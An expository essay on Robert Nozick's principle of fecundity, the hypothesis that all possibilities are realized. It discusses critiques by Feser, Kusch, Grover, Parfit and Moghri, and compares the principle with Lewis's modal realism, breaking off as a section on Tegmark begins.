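# Nozick's principle of fecundity: the hypothesis that all possibilities are realized

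## The question of why anything exists and Nozick's answer

The principle of fecundity is the hypothesis that all possibilities are realized, each in its own independent world. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1981) offered it in *Philosophical Explanations* as a possible answer to the old metaphysical question of why there is something rather than nothing. Feser (2011), in *Greene on Nozick on nothing*, points out that Nozick floats the idea without endorsing it. The physicist Brian Greene, who took a course with Nozick while Nozick was writing *Philosophical Explanations*, later discussed the hypothesis in *The Hidden Reality* under the name "Ultimate Multiverse".

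Leibniz thought "Why does anything exist?" was the first question anyone has a right to ask because "nothing is simpler and easier than something", a line quoted in Carlson and Olsson's *The Presumption of Nothingness* (2001). Philosophers who ask the question usually mean concrete things. Mawson, in *Why is there anything at all?*, illustrates the restriction with the bust of Seneca in his college room, which counts, and the number pi, which does not. Without the restriction, the question is too easy to answer. Exactly one whole number lies between the square 25 and the cube 27, so something exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nothingness* gives this proof and raises the question of why it seems like a mathematical joke.

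### Why a cause will not do

People normally explain why one thing exists by pointing to another. The earth has mountain ranges, for example, because plates on its surface collide and crumple. This doesn't work when the thing to be explained is everything there is. A designer who wanted there to be something can't be the answer, because the designer's own existence would also need explaining. A law of physics that allowed something to arise from nothing would not help either, because there could be no causal explanation of why that law held, as Parfit observes in *Why Does the Universe Exist?*

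An endless past does not remove the difficulty either. David Hume thought it might be enough to explain each event by the one before it, as one could with an infinite row of falling dominoes. But Burke (1984), in *Hume and Edwards on 'Why Is There Something Rather Than Nothing?'*, notes that someone can accept an infinite succession of events and still ask why it has occurred rather than no events.

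Paul Edwards held that the question of why anything exists has no meaning. On his account, asking why x is the case presupposes conditions other than x that could explain it, and here there can be no such conditions. Witherall, in *The Fundamental Question*, replies that Edwards has shown only that the question has no normal answer, and that an abnormal one may still be available. Mawson describes one such answer, a proof that there could not have been nothing, which would not first assume that some particular thing exists. It is an open question whether anyone can supply such a proof, but the possibility of one is enough to answer Edwards's objection.

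Nozick begins from the same predicament. Explanations either go on forever or stop at some truth that no further truth explains. In a passage that Feser quotes from page 117, Nozick considers whether such a truth would be a necessary truth or a brute fact, which has no explanation. He finds it difficult to see how a necessary truth could be the stopping point. Even if everything that exists is by its nature subject to that truth, one can ask why only things of that sort exist. In much of the chapter, he looks for a way to avoid both options.

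A possible world is a complete way for things to be, free of contradiction. Ours is one. *Cosmological Fecundity* (Grover, 1998) gives the example of another that contains only an iron sphere inscribed with the London Telephone Directory. The empty world is the possible world in which nothing exists, not even space.

Grover also borrows Derek Parfit's distinction between local and global possibilities. A local possibility is a way for one world to be, and it leaves open which other worlds exist. A global possibility is a way for the whole of reality to be, including which worlds exist. So the existence of a universe like ours is a local possibility, while the existence of a universe like ours *and nothing else* is a global one. Grover names the two extreme global possibilities. The Null Possibility is that nothing exists, and the Maximal Possibility is that every conceivable world exists.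 We know the Null Possibility is false because we exist, but our existence doesn't settle whether the Maximal Possibility is true.

A theist can give a causal explanation of why a universe like ours exists by saying that God, who lies outside that universe, created it. This explanation doesn't work for global possibilities, because God is then part of the reality whose existence is in question.

### Nothingness as a natural state

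Nozick argues that people who ask why there is something rather than nothing already assume that nothingness is a natural state. On that assumption, nothingness needs no explanation, and only departures from it do.

Nozick takes the idea of a natural state from the history of physics. Aristotle thought the natural state of a body was rest, so a moving body needed an explanation. Newton thought it was rest or uniform motion in a straight line, so only a change of speed or direction needed explaining. An Aristotelian would therefore have to explain what keeps a stone gliding through empty space at constant velocity, while a Newtonian would not. They disagree about whether the same motion needs explaining because they assume different natural states.

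Nozick calls a theory of this kind inegalitarian. It treats some possibility as the natural state and explains everything else by forces that push things away from it. Such theories are well suited to questions of the form "why X rather than Y?", but in the passage that Feser quotes from page 121, Nozick lists two things they cannot explain and must leave as brute facts: why this state, and not some other, is the natural one, and why forces of this kind, and not some other kind, produce the departures.

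Nozick's diagnosis is that the question of why anything exists involves "a presumption in favor of nothingness" (p. 122). This presumption also makes the question especially hard to answer, because anything that could explain a departure from nothingness is itself a departure from nothingness and so needs explaining too.

Nozick's most playful example of an inegalitarian theory involves a "nothingness force" that sucks things out of existence or keeps them out. He suggests (p. 123) that if the force acts on itself, it "sucks nothingness into nothingness", producing something, or perhaps every possibility. Kusch (1990) objects in *On "Why Is There Something Rather Than Nothing?"* that such a force would already be something.

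Mawson thinks one can ask why anything exists without presuming that nothingness would have been the default. If there had been nothing, he says, that would have needed an explanation just as much, though nobody would have been around to feel the need. We ask why there is something because there is something. This seems correct, and it means that Nozick has not shown the question to be confused. He has shown only that people who find the question urgent because of that presumption, as many do, need to defend it.

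Feser objects instead that Nozick gets classical theism backwards. For Aquinas and other classical theists, God could not have failed to exist, so nothingness was never the natural state. They wanted to explain the existence of things that might not have existed, such as our universe. This is a useful historical correction, but classical theism still fits Nozick's classification. A theory on which God needs no outside explanation and everything else does is still inegalitarian, with God's existence as the natural state instead of nothingness. The main disagreement is over whether such a theory leaves any brute facts. Feser holds that it does not, because a being that is pure actuality, with no unrealized potential, is self-explanatory. Readers who do not share that metaphysics will find Nozick's two remaining questions as pressing as before.

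### Giving every possibility the same chance

An egalitarian theory treats all possibilities equally. One way to do this is to give each possibility the same probability, and Carlson and Olsson find an argument of this type in Nozick's book (p. 127ff.).

The possibilities here must be global, so that exactly one of them is true. Suppose that something exists in n of them and nothing exists in one. There are then n + 1 possibilities, each with probability 1/(n + 1), so the probability that something exists is n/(n + 1). This is 3/4 if n is 3 and 99/100 if n is 99, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The calculation doesn't involve any cause or force. On this reckoning, if n is large, the existence of something is about as surprising as failing to win a large lottery with one ticket.

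Peter van Inwagen later developed a similar argument for the infinite case. If infinitely many possibilities contain something, at most one contains nothing, and all are equally probable, then the probability that nothing exists is 0. The actual reality, taken by itself, also has probability 0. This doesn't undermine the argument, which concerns the probability that something or other exists, not the probability of any particular reality.

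The probability, however, depends on how one counts the possibilities. If one counts only two, "something exists" and "nothing exists", then n = 1 and the probability that something exists is 1/2. To get a higher figure, one has to divide "something" into many possibilities while counting "nothing" as one. Most philosophers would consider this justified, on the ground that there is only one way for there to be nothing, just as there is only one set with no members.

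The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article credits John Carroll with a reason for doubt, which is that empty worlds may differ in their laws. Two worlds without any bodies could differ in how a body would move if there were one. In a world where Newton's first law holds, an undisturbed moving body would continue in a straight line, while in another world it would slow down and tend to travel in a circle. If there are n populated possibilities and m empty ones, the probability of something is n/(n + m). With three populated possibilities, raising the number of empty ones from one to three lowers this probability from 3/4 to 1/2. The number of empty possibilities may be very large. If the strength of gravity in an empty world can be any real number between 0 and 1, there are already more empty worlds than whole numbers. If there are infinitely many possibilities of both kinds, the fraction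 has no definite value.

A defender could deny that there can be laws when nothing exists to obey them. John Heil would go further and do without laws of nature altogether, explaining the order of the world by the powers of the things in it. On either view, there is again only one empty world. But then the argument, which seemed to require only simple counting, depends on a disputed theory of laws.

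Carlson and Olsson attack the assumption that all possible universes are equally probable. They imagine universes that contain only a fair coin and a machine that tosses it until it lands tails. In one universe the sequence is T, in the next HT, then HHT, and so on without end. If these universes were equally probable, tails would be as likely to first come up on the quadrillionth toss as on the first. But the chance that tails first comes up on the first toss is 1/2, on the second 1/4, and on the third 1/8. These universes are therefore not equally probable, so it cannot be generally true that all possible universes are.

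Van Inwagen offers an opposing analogy. At rallies in China, thousands of people held up red or white cards to form a portrait of Mao. If saboteurs had scrambled the seating at random, nobody should have expected to see pure white merely because it is the simplest pattern. Carlson and Olsson answer that pure white is simple only because thousands of separate cards match, whereas nothingness does not depend on the state of any objects. Their reply removes van Inwagen's reason for insisting that nothingness cannot be more probable than its rivals, though it does not prove that nothingness is more probable.

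### Realizing every possibility

The equal-probability argument gives every possibility the same chance of being realized, but only one is. Nozick's other egalitarian theory is the principle of fecundity. If the aim is to treat all possibilities on a par, he writes, "one way to do this is to say that all possibilities are realized" (p. 128, quoted in Kusch).

The principle of fecundity would contradict itself without the clause about independent worlds. Napoleon was born on Corsica, but he might have been born elsewhere. These possibilities cannot both be realized in one world, but they can be in two worlds that have no connection in space, time or causation. Carlson and Olsson add the proviso that the Napoleon of one world is not strictly the same man as the Napoleon of the other.

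Nozick's reply to the question of why there is something rather than nothing is "There isn't. There's both" (p. 130). Anyone who asks why X rather than Y assumes that X is the case and Y is not. If a shop opened on both Monday and Tuesday, we can't explain why it opened on Monday rather than Tuesday, because it didn't. Likewise, if all possibilities are realized, the possibility of there being nothing is realized in the empty world and the possibilities of there being something are realized in all the others, so there is no need to explain why one possibility was realized rather than another.

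Nozick's reply, "There's both", depends on what "nothing" means. It works if nothingness is a local possibility, an empty world among the rest, but fails if nothingness is the Null Possibility, because fecundity amounts to the Maximal Possibility and the two exclude each other. Carlson and Olsson understand nothingness in the second way, and their "Minimal Universe" is a reality with no worlds in it. The reply would hardly satisfy someone who asks why reality is not like that. Kusch finds it awkward to say that an empty world exists, because this makes an existence claim about the case in which one wanted to make none. David Lewis, whose modal realism is the best-known relative of Nozick's principle, denied that there is an empty world.

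### Does this explain anything?

Kusch makes fun of the reply with a story about a student. Barney is waiting for a test result, and Fred asks why Barney will get a B rather than an A. Robert answers that the question is inegalitarian and that Barney will get both grades. Kusch concludes that this sort of egalitarian gives funny answers to serious questions.

The story shows that fecundity cannot replace ordinary explanation. Fred is asking about the Barney in front of him, who will get exactly one grade, and what Barney wrote and how the teacher marked it explain that grade. Barneys in other worlds are irrelevant. But it is less clear that the joke bears on the question of why anything exists. Barney's B has causes within his world, and a defender of fecundity can accept them all. No comparable explanation is available for why there are any worlds, which is the reason for considering so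 strange an answer.

Feser's more fundamental objection is that the existence of every possible universe, by itself, only adds to what needs explaining. Suppose somebody asks why there is a cup on the table and is told that there are two cups, so the one cup needs no special explanation. This doesn't help, because now there are two cups to explain. Ten cups would leave more to explain, and every possible cup would leave more still.

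That may not always be so. If every ticket in the lottery won, we would no longer have to explain why ticket 7 won and ticket 8 lost, but we would have to explain why the organisers paid out on all of them. Fecundity similarly seems to remove the question of why this world is actual rather than another, but not the question of why anything is actual. Parfit agrees that it would need less explanation if all possibilities were actual than if only one were, but adds that we could still ask why any are. Feser's cups are a good reply to anyone who thinks that numbers alone answer that further question.

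The existence of other worlds does not answer the question either. Grover points out that if worlds are isolated, it is unclear how one world's existence could explain another's. At most, the other worlds make the existence of ours less surprising. Any fuller explanation has to come from the principle and whatever makes it true.

Grover also objects to the egalitarian starting point. He grants that Nozick is right about strong inegalitarianism, the view that existence needs explanation and nothingness does not. But he defends a weaker version, on which nothingness is *less* in need of explanation than the existence of any particular something. Asking why there is something leads us to ask why there is this something and not some other. If there had been nothing, that second question would not have arisen, because "nothings are all alike".

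This claim is modest and attractive, although empty worlds with different laws would undermine it if there are any. It also relies on simplicity being a guide to truth. Carlson and Olsson, who defend the special simplicity of nothingness at length, admit that scientists may value simple theories mainly because they are easier to work with. In that case, the simplicity of nothingness would be no reason to expect it.

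More importantly for Nozick, weak inegalitarianism compares nothing with *particular* somethings, and fecundity does not involve any particular something. Grover concedes that if every possible world exists, even the weak view loses its justification. Perhaps "everything" is as simple as "nothing", since a rule that always answers "yes" is just as short as one that always answers "no". But Grover adds that the existence of everything may strike us as a very special possibility, more in need of explanation than the existence of a few things. Simplicity therefore does little to decide between everything and nothing.

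### How far arbitrariness takes the argument

Peter Unger strengthened the case for "all" in *Minimizing Arbitrariness* (1984), where he argued for infinitely many isolated concrete worlds. In his examples, as reported by Carlson and Olsson, nothing in our world travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres a second, and there are four basic forces. If ours is the only world, it looks arbitrary that it has this speed limit rather than another or none, and four forces rather than two or ten. If every possibility is realized somewhere, worlds with other limits and other numbers of forces exist too, so four has no special status in reality as a whole. This is a better argument than a bare appeal to numbers because it points to facts that would be unexplained if there were only one world, but not if every possible world existed.

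A reality with no worlds, however, treats all possible worlds alike, just as a reality with all of them does, so avoiding arbitrariness is not by itself a reason to prefer either. Carlson and Olsson try to break the tie in favour of none by asking how many copies there are of each kind of world. Giving every kind the same number of copies would be fair between kinds, but the number itself could still be arbitrary. If there is one copy of each, we can ask why there are not two, and any other positive finite number raises the same problem. Infinitely many copies would not solve it, because in set theory every infinite number has a greater one. On their argument, only zero avoids the problem. Unger found one copy and infinitely many about equally appealing, and Carlson and Olsson complain that he gives no strong reason for choosing one copy.

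Defenders of fecundity have two replies. First, Unger was asking which arrangement is least arbitrary given that our world exists, so the number of worlds cannot be zero. Second, if the empty world is itself a possibility, as Nozick supposes, then a reality in which nothing exists realizes that one possibility and excludes the rest, so it is not neutral.

The problem of copies is harder to answer. If a possible world is a complete way for things to be, then two exact duplicates are one possibility realized twice. Every possibility could be realized once, or seven times, or infinitely often, and the principle of fecundity would be true in each case. The principle therefore leaves at least one fact about reality unsettled, unless exact duplicates are impossible. Mathematics may raise a more serious problem. In many debates about what exists, a dislike of arbitrariness pushes philosophers towards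 all-or-nothing views. Builes argues in *Ontology and Arbitrariness* that the same dislike can also motivate a popular thesis in the philosophy of mathematics that rules out the "all" side in many of these debates.

So Unger's argument gives someone who already dislikes brute facts a reason to prefer all worlds to one, but not a way to avoid brute facts entirely. The realization of all possibilities would still be an unexplained fact, unless the principle of fecundity could explain its own truth, as Nozick thought it might.

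## Whether the principle can explain itself

If all possibilities are realized, one can still ask why they are. Citing a deeper principle only raises the same question about that principle. Nozick (1981), in *Why is there something rather than nothing?*, the chapter of *Philosophical Explanations* that introduces fecundity, suggested that the deepest principle might explain its own truth by being an instance of itself. He called this self-subsumption.

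### How self-subsumption works

People often explain a fact by bringing it under a general law. This copper wire conducts electricity because all copper does. In self-subsumption, the general principle and the instance are the same. Take a principle P of the form "All principles of kind C are true". The reasoning then has three steps:

1. All principles of kind C are true. (This is P.)
2. P is a principle of kind C.
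3. Therefore, P is true.

The argument is valid, but its first step is P itself, so it gives anyone who doubts P no reason to believe it. Moghri (2023), in *An Axiological Ultimate Explanation for Existence*, illustrates the point with the sentence "Every sentence of exactly eight words is true". That sentence has eight words, so it covers itself, and if it were true, its truth would follow from it. But it is false, because "The moon is made entirely of green cheese" also has eight words.

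Nozick conceded that self-subsumption does not prove a principle true. He claimed only that if a self-subsuming principle is true, it can explain its own truth. We would still need some other reason to think it true, and it might have a further explanation.

Many philosophers doubt even the conditional claim. Marc Lange, whom Moghri quotes, speaks of a "general prohibition against self-explanation". "It is raining, therefore it is raining" is also valid, but it explains nothing. Self-subsumption differs in that it relies on a generalization, as ordinary explanations by law do. Moghri adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has given a reason why a contingent fact could not explain itself, but Parfit does offer one, discussed below.

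Witherall treats self-subsumption as a version of the view that something exists necessarily, since the deepest principle would take over God's role of explaining everything, including itself. This seems hasty, because a principle can subsume itself and still be false, like the eight-word sentence, and a necessary truth could not have been false.

When the scheme is applied to fecundity, the relevant kind is whatever is possible. The first premise is that all possibilities are realized. The second is that this principle is itself a possibility. It follows that the principle is realized. Critics have attacked the second premise.

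### The possibility that fecundity is false

Michael Wedin objected in 1985 that Nozick uses "possibility" and "possible world" interchangeably. As Moghri explains the objection, possibilities can conflict, so they cannot all be realized in the same realm. Nozick's independent worlds allow for such conflicts, but they do not resolve the problem with the second step of his argument. "All possible worlds exist" describes the whole of reality rather than a way for one world to be, so it is a global possibility.

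Witherall dismissed fecundity because it implies that something and nothing are both realized, which he called an explicit contradiction. There is no contradiction if "nothing" means a world with nothing in it, because such a world can be realized alongside worlds that contain something. But Moghri reports a version from Witherall's later book that is harder to answer. It seems possible that not all possibilities are realized. If every possibility is realized, then this one is too, and so not all possibilities are realized. This argument has the same form as Nozick's own, with a different possibility at the second step.

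One reply is that fecundity could not have been false, so its falsity is not among the possibilities. But then fecundity would be a necessary truth, and self-subsumption would have nothing left to explain. Grover also finds the reply implausible, because it seems that there could have been nothing at all.

Moghri instead proposes that worlds make up larger units, which he calls realities. Suppose there are only three possible worlds, A, B and C. They form eight sets: one with no members, three with one, three with two, and one with all three. He proposes that all eight exist as separate realities. "All possible worlds exist" is true in the reality that contains A, B and C, and "not all possible worlds exist" is true in the other seven, so the two claims no longer conflict.

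This probably does not realize the possibility Witherall had in mind, which was that some worlds do not exist anywhere. If Ann, Ben and Carla share a house, the pair of Ann and Ben exists, but it isn't true that only Ann and Ben live there. Similarly, if A, B and C all exist, the existence of the set containing A and B does not mean that C doesn't exist.

The contradiction also returns one level up. If there are eight possible realities, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible collections of them, and all but one of these collections leave out at least one reality. Moghri holds that nobody can revive the objection this way, because every set of worlds exists at the fundamental level. But even if all eight realities exist, it does not follow that all eight had to exist. If fewer could have existed, unrestricted fecundity requires that possibility to be realized too. Adding a third level, at which all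 256 collections exist, raises the same question again, and no level is the last because a set always has more subsets than members.

A simpler solution is to restrict the principle to local possibilities, so that every way for a world to be is realized in some world. The restricted principle is consistent, because "not all possible worlds exist" is not a way for a world to be. But neither is "all possible worlds exist", so the principle does not cover itself and leaves its own truth unexplained. This is a serious difficulty for Nozick's proposal, since fecundity applies to itself only if it ranges over global possibilities, and in that case it contradicts itself.

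### A law or a mere generalization

Even if this difficulty has a solution, fecundity might be a universal generalization that just happens to be true, as Joseph Smith objected in 1988. If every coin in a drawer is silver, that fact does not explain why any particular coin is silver, or why the drawer holds only silver coins. Such a generalization cannot govern anything, including itself, so fecundity has to be a law for its self-subsumption to explain why it holds.

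Moghri replies that a reality containing all possible worlds would be unusually free of arbitrariness, a feature that Unger had already used to argue for such a reality. Reality is very unlikely to have this feature by accident, so if fecundity is true, it probably results from a fundamental law.

This is a reasonable answer to Smith, but it doesn't help Nozick much. If all possible worlds exist *because* that is the least arbitrary arrangement, then the explanation is a law that favours the least arbitrary arrangement, and fecundity is one of its consequences. Moghri also suggests that the principle that does the explaining is deeper than the one it explains, because the first holds at the level of realities and the second holds in a possible world. That would make the explanation less circular, but only by treating the two as separate facts, and it would leave the deeper one unexplained.

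### Limited fecundity

Nozick conceded that our world appears more unified than our origin and survival required. If every possible world exists, it is hard to see why we should find ourselves in such an orderly one, or why we should trust that it will stay orderly. He therefore considered limited fecundity, a principle that all and only the possibilities with some stated feature are realized.

Not every limited principle can subsume itself. For example, "All possible worlds made entirely of iron exist" does not apply to its own truth, because the existence of all those worlds is not made of iron. To subsume itself, a limited principle must use a feature that a whole reality can have as well as a single world, such as simplicity or goodness. With the right feature, it might also escape Witherall's contradiction. If the possibility that the principle is false lacks the feature, the principle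 does not require that possibility to be realized.

But limited fecundity has its own problem, which Nozick recognized. Several limited principles, each built on a different feature, might subsume themselves, so self-subsumption cannot explain why one of them holds and the others do not. The eight-word sentence has the same problem, because "Every sentence containing the word 'sentence' is true" also covers itself. Unlike unrestricted fecundity, a limited principle privileges some possibilities over others, so it brings back the sort of question that Nozick's egalitarian approach was meant to remove.

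Nozick did not say which feature the limited principle should use, and Alan Lacey, in his book on Nozick, complains of extreme obscurity at this point. Nozick also asked whether "exists" and "does not exist" cover every case. Kusch notes that Nozick relied on mystical experience to answer that they do not. Wedin objects mainly to this appeal. He argues that Nozick's reasoning blurs the difference between things that merely do not exist and things that "nonexist", and that mystical practice cannot complete an argument from pure reason.

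Moghri thinks Nozick did not need this complication. If the question is why there are any concrete things, it does not apply to abstract things, much as "coloured" and "uncoloured" do not apply to things that are not in space. This seems right. None of the three steps of self-subsumption uses a category beyond existence and nonexistence, so a defender can drop the mysticism without losing much.

### The existence of all valuable worlds

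Moghri proposes instead that all valuable possible worlds exist. He argues that the existence of all valuable worlds is itself a valuable possibility, so the principle applies to its own truth.

Moghri's proposal combines ideas from two philosophers who think the world exists because of its value. John Leslie holds that goodness can bring things into existence without an agent acting on it, and that all good possible worlds are required to exist. His notion of ethical value is wide enough to include a world's lawfulness. Nicholas Rescher puts more weight on order, simplicity and variety. He thinks that the best possible world exists, and that the principle selecting it is true because its being true is also for the best. Moghri takes the many worlds from Leslie and this self-subsumption from Rescher. He points out that Leslie rejects self-subsumption and Rescher rejects fecundity.

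The idea that value could create something is strange, but it also appears in theism. Moghri cites William Lane Craig, who says that God needs no cause because God's essence is perfect. If perfection can explain why God exists, then perhaps value can explain why the world exists, without God as an intermediary. Parfit makes the same point in *Why anything?* (1998).

Moghri's principle has two advantages over its sources. First, our world only has to be good enough to be among the valuable worlds, not the best possible one, which makes its evils easier to accept. Second, if valuable worlds have to be orderly, the principle gives us a reason to expect order in ours.

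However, the principle as stated concerns worlds, while the possibility it is supposed to cover concerns the whole of reality. To cover itself, the principle would have to become "All valuable realities exist". But a reality containing just two good worlds would also be valuable, and it cannot exist if all good worlds exist. Moghri anticipates a version of this objection and answers that value can bring about only one unified reality, the one with the most value, which contains all good worlds.

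That answer changes the principle by requiring reality as a whole to be the best, while each world only has to be good. "The best reality obtains" then explains why all good worlds exist, but only with an extra premise about how a reality's value depends on the values of its worlds. Suppose one world has a value of 10 and another a value of 2. Adding the second world to a reality that contains only the first raises the total value from 10 to 12 but lowers the average from 10 to 6. The best reality therefore includes the second world if the total matters, but not if the average does. If the total matters, there may also be no best reality, since one could always add another copy of a good world.

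Moghri answers the question of rival principles by saying that nobody has yet proposed another self-subsuming limited principle, and that if someone does, we should prefer the simpler one. This is sensible advice about what to believe, but it doesn't explain why one principle is true and the other isn't.

### Parfit's Selectors

Parfit approaches the problem without assuming that the final explanation must explain itself. His All Worlds Hypothesis is what Grover calls the Maximal Possibility. If it is true, reality is the fullest it could be. Parfit thinks this would be too great a coincidence to believe, and that the hypothesis would probably be true because it describes the fullest way for reality to be. A Selector is a feature that explains in this way why one global possibility obtains.

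The existence of all worlds would be the fullest way for reality to be even if only some of them existed. So the fact that they all exist could not, conversely, explain why this way is the fullest.

Few features are credible Selectors. Parfit imagines that exactly 58 worlds exist. The number 58 is special in a way, as the smallest sum of seven different primes (2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17), but it would be more reasonable to think that there merely happened to be 58 worlds than that they existed for that reason. The credible features include containing all possible worlds, containing none, being the best, being the least arbitrary, and having the most elegant laws.

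To show when a result calls for explanation, Parfit describes a gaoler who will shoot a prisoner unless the prisoner draws the longest of a thousand straws. If the prisoner draws it, he should suspect that someone rigged the draw. If a fair lottery picks one survivor from a thousand condemned people, the winner has no such reason for suspicion. In a letter to the *London Review of Books*, which had published the essay, Haim Gaifman described a lottery in which an official goes down a list of names, drawing a straw for each until the long one appears. The first person on the list wins on the first draw. Since this is just what happened with the gaoler, Gaifman asked why it should matter that the official would have kept drawing if the first straw had been short.

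Gaifman's case suggests that whether a result needs explaining depends partly on whether some credible hypothesis would have made it likely. A staged execution would make the gaoler's lucky draw certain, while someone rigging the lottery could have favoured any of a thousand people. Fullness passes this test if a law of fullness is credible, since such a law would guarantee that all worlds exist.

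On what Parfit calls the Maximalist View, the highest law is that being possible and part of the fullest way reality could be is enough for something to be actual. He contrasts this with the Brute Fact View, on which reality merely happens to be as it is.

We can then ask why fullness, rather than goodness or simplicity, is the Selector. A higher Selector might explain this, but Parfit denies that the highest Selector could explain its own position. He thinks it makes no sense to say that goodness is the highest Selector because that is best, or that non-arbitrariness is the highest because that is least arbitrary, since a Selector "cannot settle anything unless it does rule". An infinite series of Selectors would not help, because we could still ask why that series held rather than another.

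This is the reason that Moghri said nobody had given. A defender of Nozick can reply that he claimed only that a principle's truth, once granted, has an explanation, not that a principle makes itself true. But the question was why this principle holds and its rivals do not. A rule based on goodness and a rule based on non-arbitrariness would each meet their own standard, so meeting its own standard cannot explain why one holds rather than the other. Parfit's argument seems decisive against self-subsumption as an answer to that question.

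Even Roberts (2014), who thinks that value does explain the world, agrees. *Axiarchism and Selectors* compares a self-validating principle to a ruler who issues a law requiring people to obey him. Ralph Cudworth had argued in the seventeenth century that such a law is useless, because it is unnecessary if people already had to obey the ruler and gives them no reason to start if they did not.

Roberts nevertheless thinks that goodness can be the final explanation, because ethical requirements have authority without needing anything to confer it. Being the fullest world is no reason for a world to exist, whereas the best world ought to exist. This does distinguish goodness from fullness, but an "ought" does not normally bring about what it requires, since people often break promises they ought to keep. Parfit finds it inconceivable that undeserved suffering might not have been bad, but conceivable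 that value might not have ruled reality. He also thinks the amount of apparently pointless suffering in our world shows that value does not rule reality.

Parfit concludes that if there is a highest Selector, it must merely happen to be the highest. He denies that this concedes everything to the Brute Fact View, because an explanation that rests on a brute fact can still explain other facts, as most scientific explanations do. It would be amazing if the fullest of countless global possibilities obtained by chance, but much less surprising if fullness happened to rule, since there are only a few credible Selectors.

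### Whether everything is too special to exist

Grover draws a conclusion less favorable to the principle from the same coincidence. He accepts that there may be enough universes to make one like ours unsurprising. But he thinks the reasoning that supports many universes counts against the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. We posit many universes to avoid saying that something very special happened by chance, and the Maximal Possibility is at least as special as a single universe suited to life.

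The three-world example shows how special a reality containing every possible world would be. All three worlds exist in only one of the eight global possibilities. If the eight were equally likely, that one would have a probability of 1/8. With ten possible worlds there would be 1,024 global possibilities, and the probability would fall below one in a thousand. Equal likelihood is a questionable assumption, but Grover needs only the weaker claim that, without some principle of selection, some possible worlds would probably exist but not all.

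A defender of fecundity could say that existence is the default, so whatever can exist does exist unless something prevents it. Grover answers that this merely reverses the old assumption that nothingness is the default, and is no better justified. He also does not think a principle of selection would complete the explanation, since we would still want to know why that principle operated and not another.

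Grover concludes that, since reality might have been empty, the belief that every possible world exists is hard to justify. This goes too far, because the possibility of there being nothing shows only that fecundity is not a necessary truth, and a law of fullness might hold without being necessary. Grover and Parfit agree that the existence of all worlds would be very unlikely to be an accident, but they disagree about whether to take the Maximalist law seriously as an alternative to accident. Parfit's observation that there are few credible Selectors gives the law some support but does not make it probable. Parfit also says that the simplest explanatory possibility is that there is no Selector.

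## Comparison with Lewis's modal realism and Tegmark's mathematical universe

The idea that whatever can exist does exist is much older than Nozick's principle. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy called it the principle of plenitude and traced it to Plato. But it usually concerned a single universe. Kragh (2019) explains in *Physics and the Totalitarian Principle* that later versions require each possibility to occur at some time and place in our universe, while Nozick gives each its own independent world.

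### Lewis's concrete worlds

David Lewis's modal realism is the modern view closest to Nozick's. It holds that all possible worlds exist as concretely as ours does. If there could have been talking donkeys, there are some, in a world with no connection to ours in space, time or causation. Lewis treated "actual" as a word like "here". People in London and Sydney use "here" for different places, and neither place is more real than the other. Likewise, we call our world actual because we live in it, and the inhabitants of other worlds can truly call theirs actual too.

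Lewis believed this because possible worlds are useful. Bricker (2014), in *David Lewis*, lists language, science, knowledge, logic and ethics among the subjects in which philosophers have used them to analyse key concepts. On this analysis, "it is possible that P" means that P is true in some world, and "it is necessary that P" means that P is true in all of them. "If she had struck the match, it would have lit" means, roughly, that the match lights in the worlds most like ours in which she strikes it. In a 1984 letter that the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield reprints in *The Multiverse* (2026), Lewis wrote that "systematic philosophy goes more smoothly if we suppose that there are many worlds", and that he took this to be a good reason to believe in them.

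One could instead keep possible worlds but make them abstract, for example as sets built out of actual things. Butterfield explains Lewis's objection to this with an example about himself. He was not in Rome in August 2024, but he could have been. If we represent Rome in that month by the set of everything in it, a set that includes both Butterfield and the Pope can represent his being there. But we can just as easily put Butterfield into the set of fried eggs, and he could not have been a fried egg. We have to know what is possible before we can pick out the sets that represent real possibilities, and the worlds were supposed to explain what is possible. On Lewis's own view, Butterfield could have been in Rome because someone sufficiently like him, a "counterpart", is in Rome in another world, and he could not have been a fried egg because no fried egg is sufficiently like him.

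Butterfield accepts this objection to sets but cannot believe modal realism either, and he reports that almost no philosopher does. He leaves open what a possible world is. Lewis conceded that most of the benefits of possible worlds do not depend on the worlds being concrete.

*Information Is Not Physical* (2026) takes the more cautious view that statements about what could have happened are objectively true or false because of the actual laws of nature and initial conditions, so no other worlds need to exist. This works well for questions such as whether a match that nobody struck could have lit. But the account covers only what our laws allow, and Lewis and Nozick also consider worlds with other laws. It is less clear what in our world could determine which of those worlds are possible.

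### The missing empty world

Lewis, as quoted by Kusch, defined a world as "a maximal mereological sum of spatiotemporally interrelated things", meaning a whole made up of things that are all related to one another in space and time, with nothing so related left out. There is no empty world, because without things there is nothing to make up a whole. Since whatever is true in every world is necessary, it is necessary that something exists.

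Lewis's notion of a world does not allow an empty world. Nozick cannot accept this, because his reply "There's both" relies on one. Kusch objects that Nozick never says how Lewis's notion could be changed to allow an empty world. Kusch also doubts that anyone could make the change without giving up other parts of modal realism, such as the treatment of "actual".

That further doubt seems unfounded. Nobody in a world containing only an iron sphere can use the word "actual" either, and this causes Lewis no trouble. It is also a little unfair to expect Nozick to amend a definition that Lewis published five years after *Philosophical Explanations*. But Kusch's main objection is good. For Lewis, a possibility of this kind is realized when a world that fits it exists, and no object could be a world with nothing in it. Nozick might answer that the empty possibility is realized without anything having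 to exist. But then it is hard to see how it could fail to be realized. It would be realized even if ours were the only world with anything in it, and "There's both" would be true without the principle of fecundity.

Kusch also objects to Lewis, who replied to the question of why there is something rather than nothing, "If there were nothing, you wouldn't be here to ask ..." Kusch argues that people who find the question genuine have some reason to doubt a theory that makes it silly. This objection is fair, because it seems that there could have been nothing, and a definition of "world" gives little reason to think otherwise.

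Lewis and Nozick also appealed to many worlds for different reasons. As Butterfield observes, philosophers who believe in many worlds usually argue that these worlds give the best account of some problematic concept, and Lewis is the clearest case. Nozick wanted to explain existence. According to *Metaphysics II*, a chapter on this part of his work, he emphasized explanation as the proper aim of philosophy.

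For Lewis, being possible means being true in some world. "Only some of the worlds exist" is therefore not possible, because it does not describe any single world. So, on this analysis, the existence of all the worlds could not have been otherwise, which leaves nothing for self-subsumption to explain.

### Tegmark's mathematical structures

Anyone who believes in all possible worlds needs some way to tell which worlds are possible. Lewis could not appeal to possibility here, because he defined it in terms of worlds. He relied instead on a principle of recombination, according to which, roughly, copies of things from different worlds can exist together in one world. If one world contains a horse and another contains a horn, some world contains a horse with a horn.

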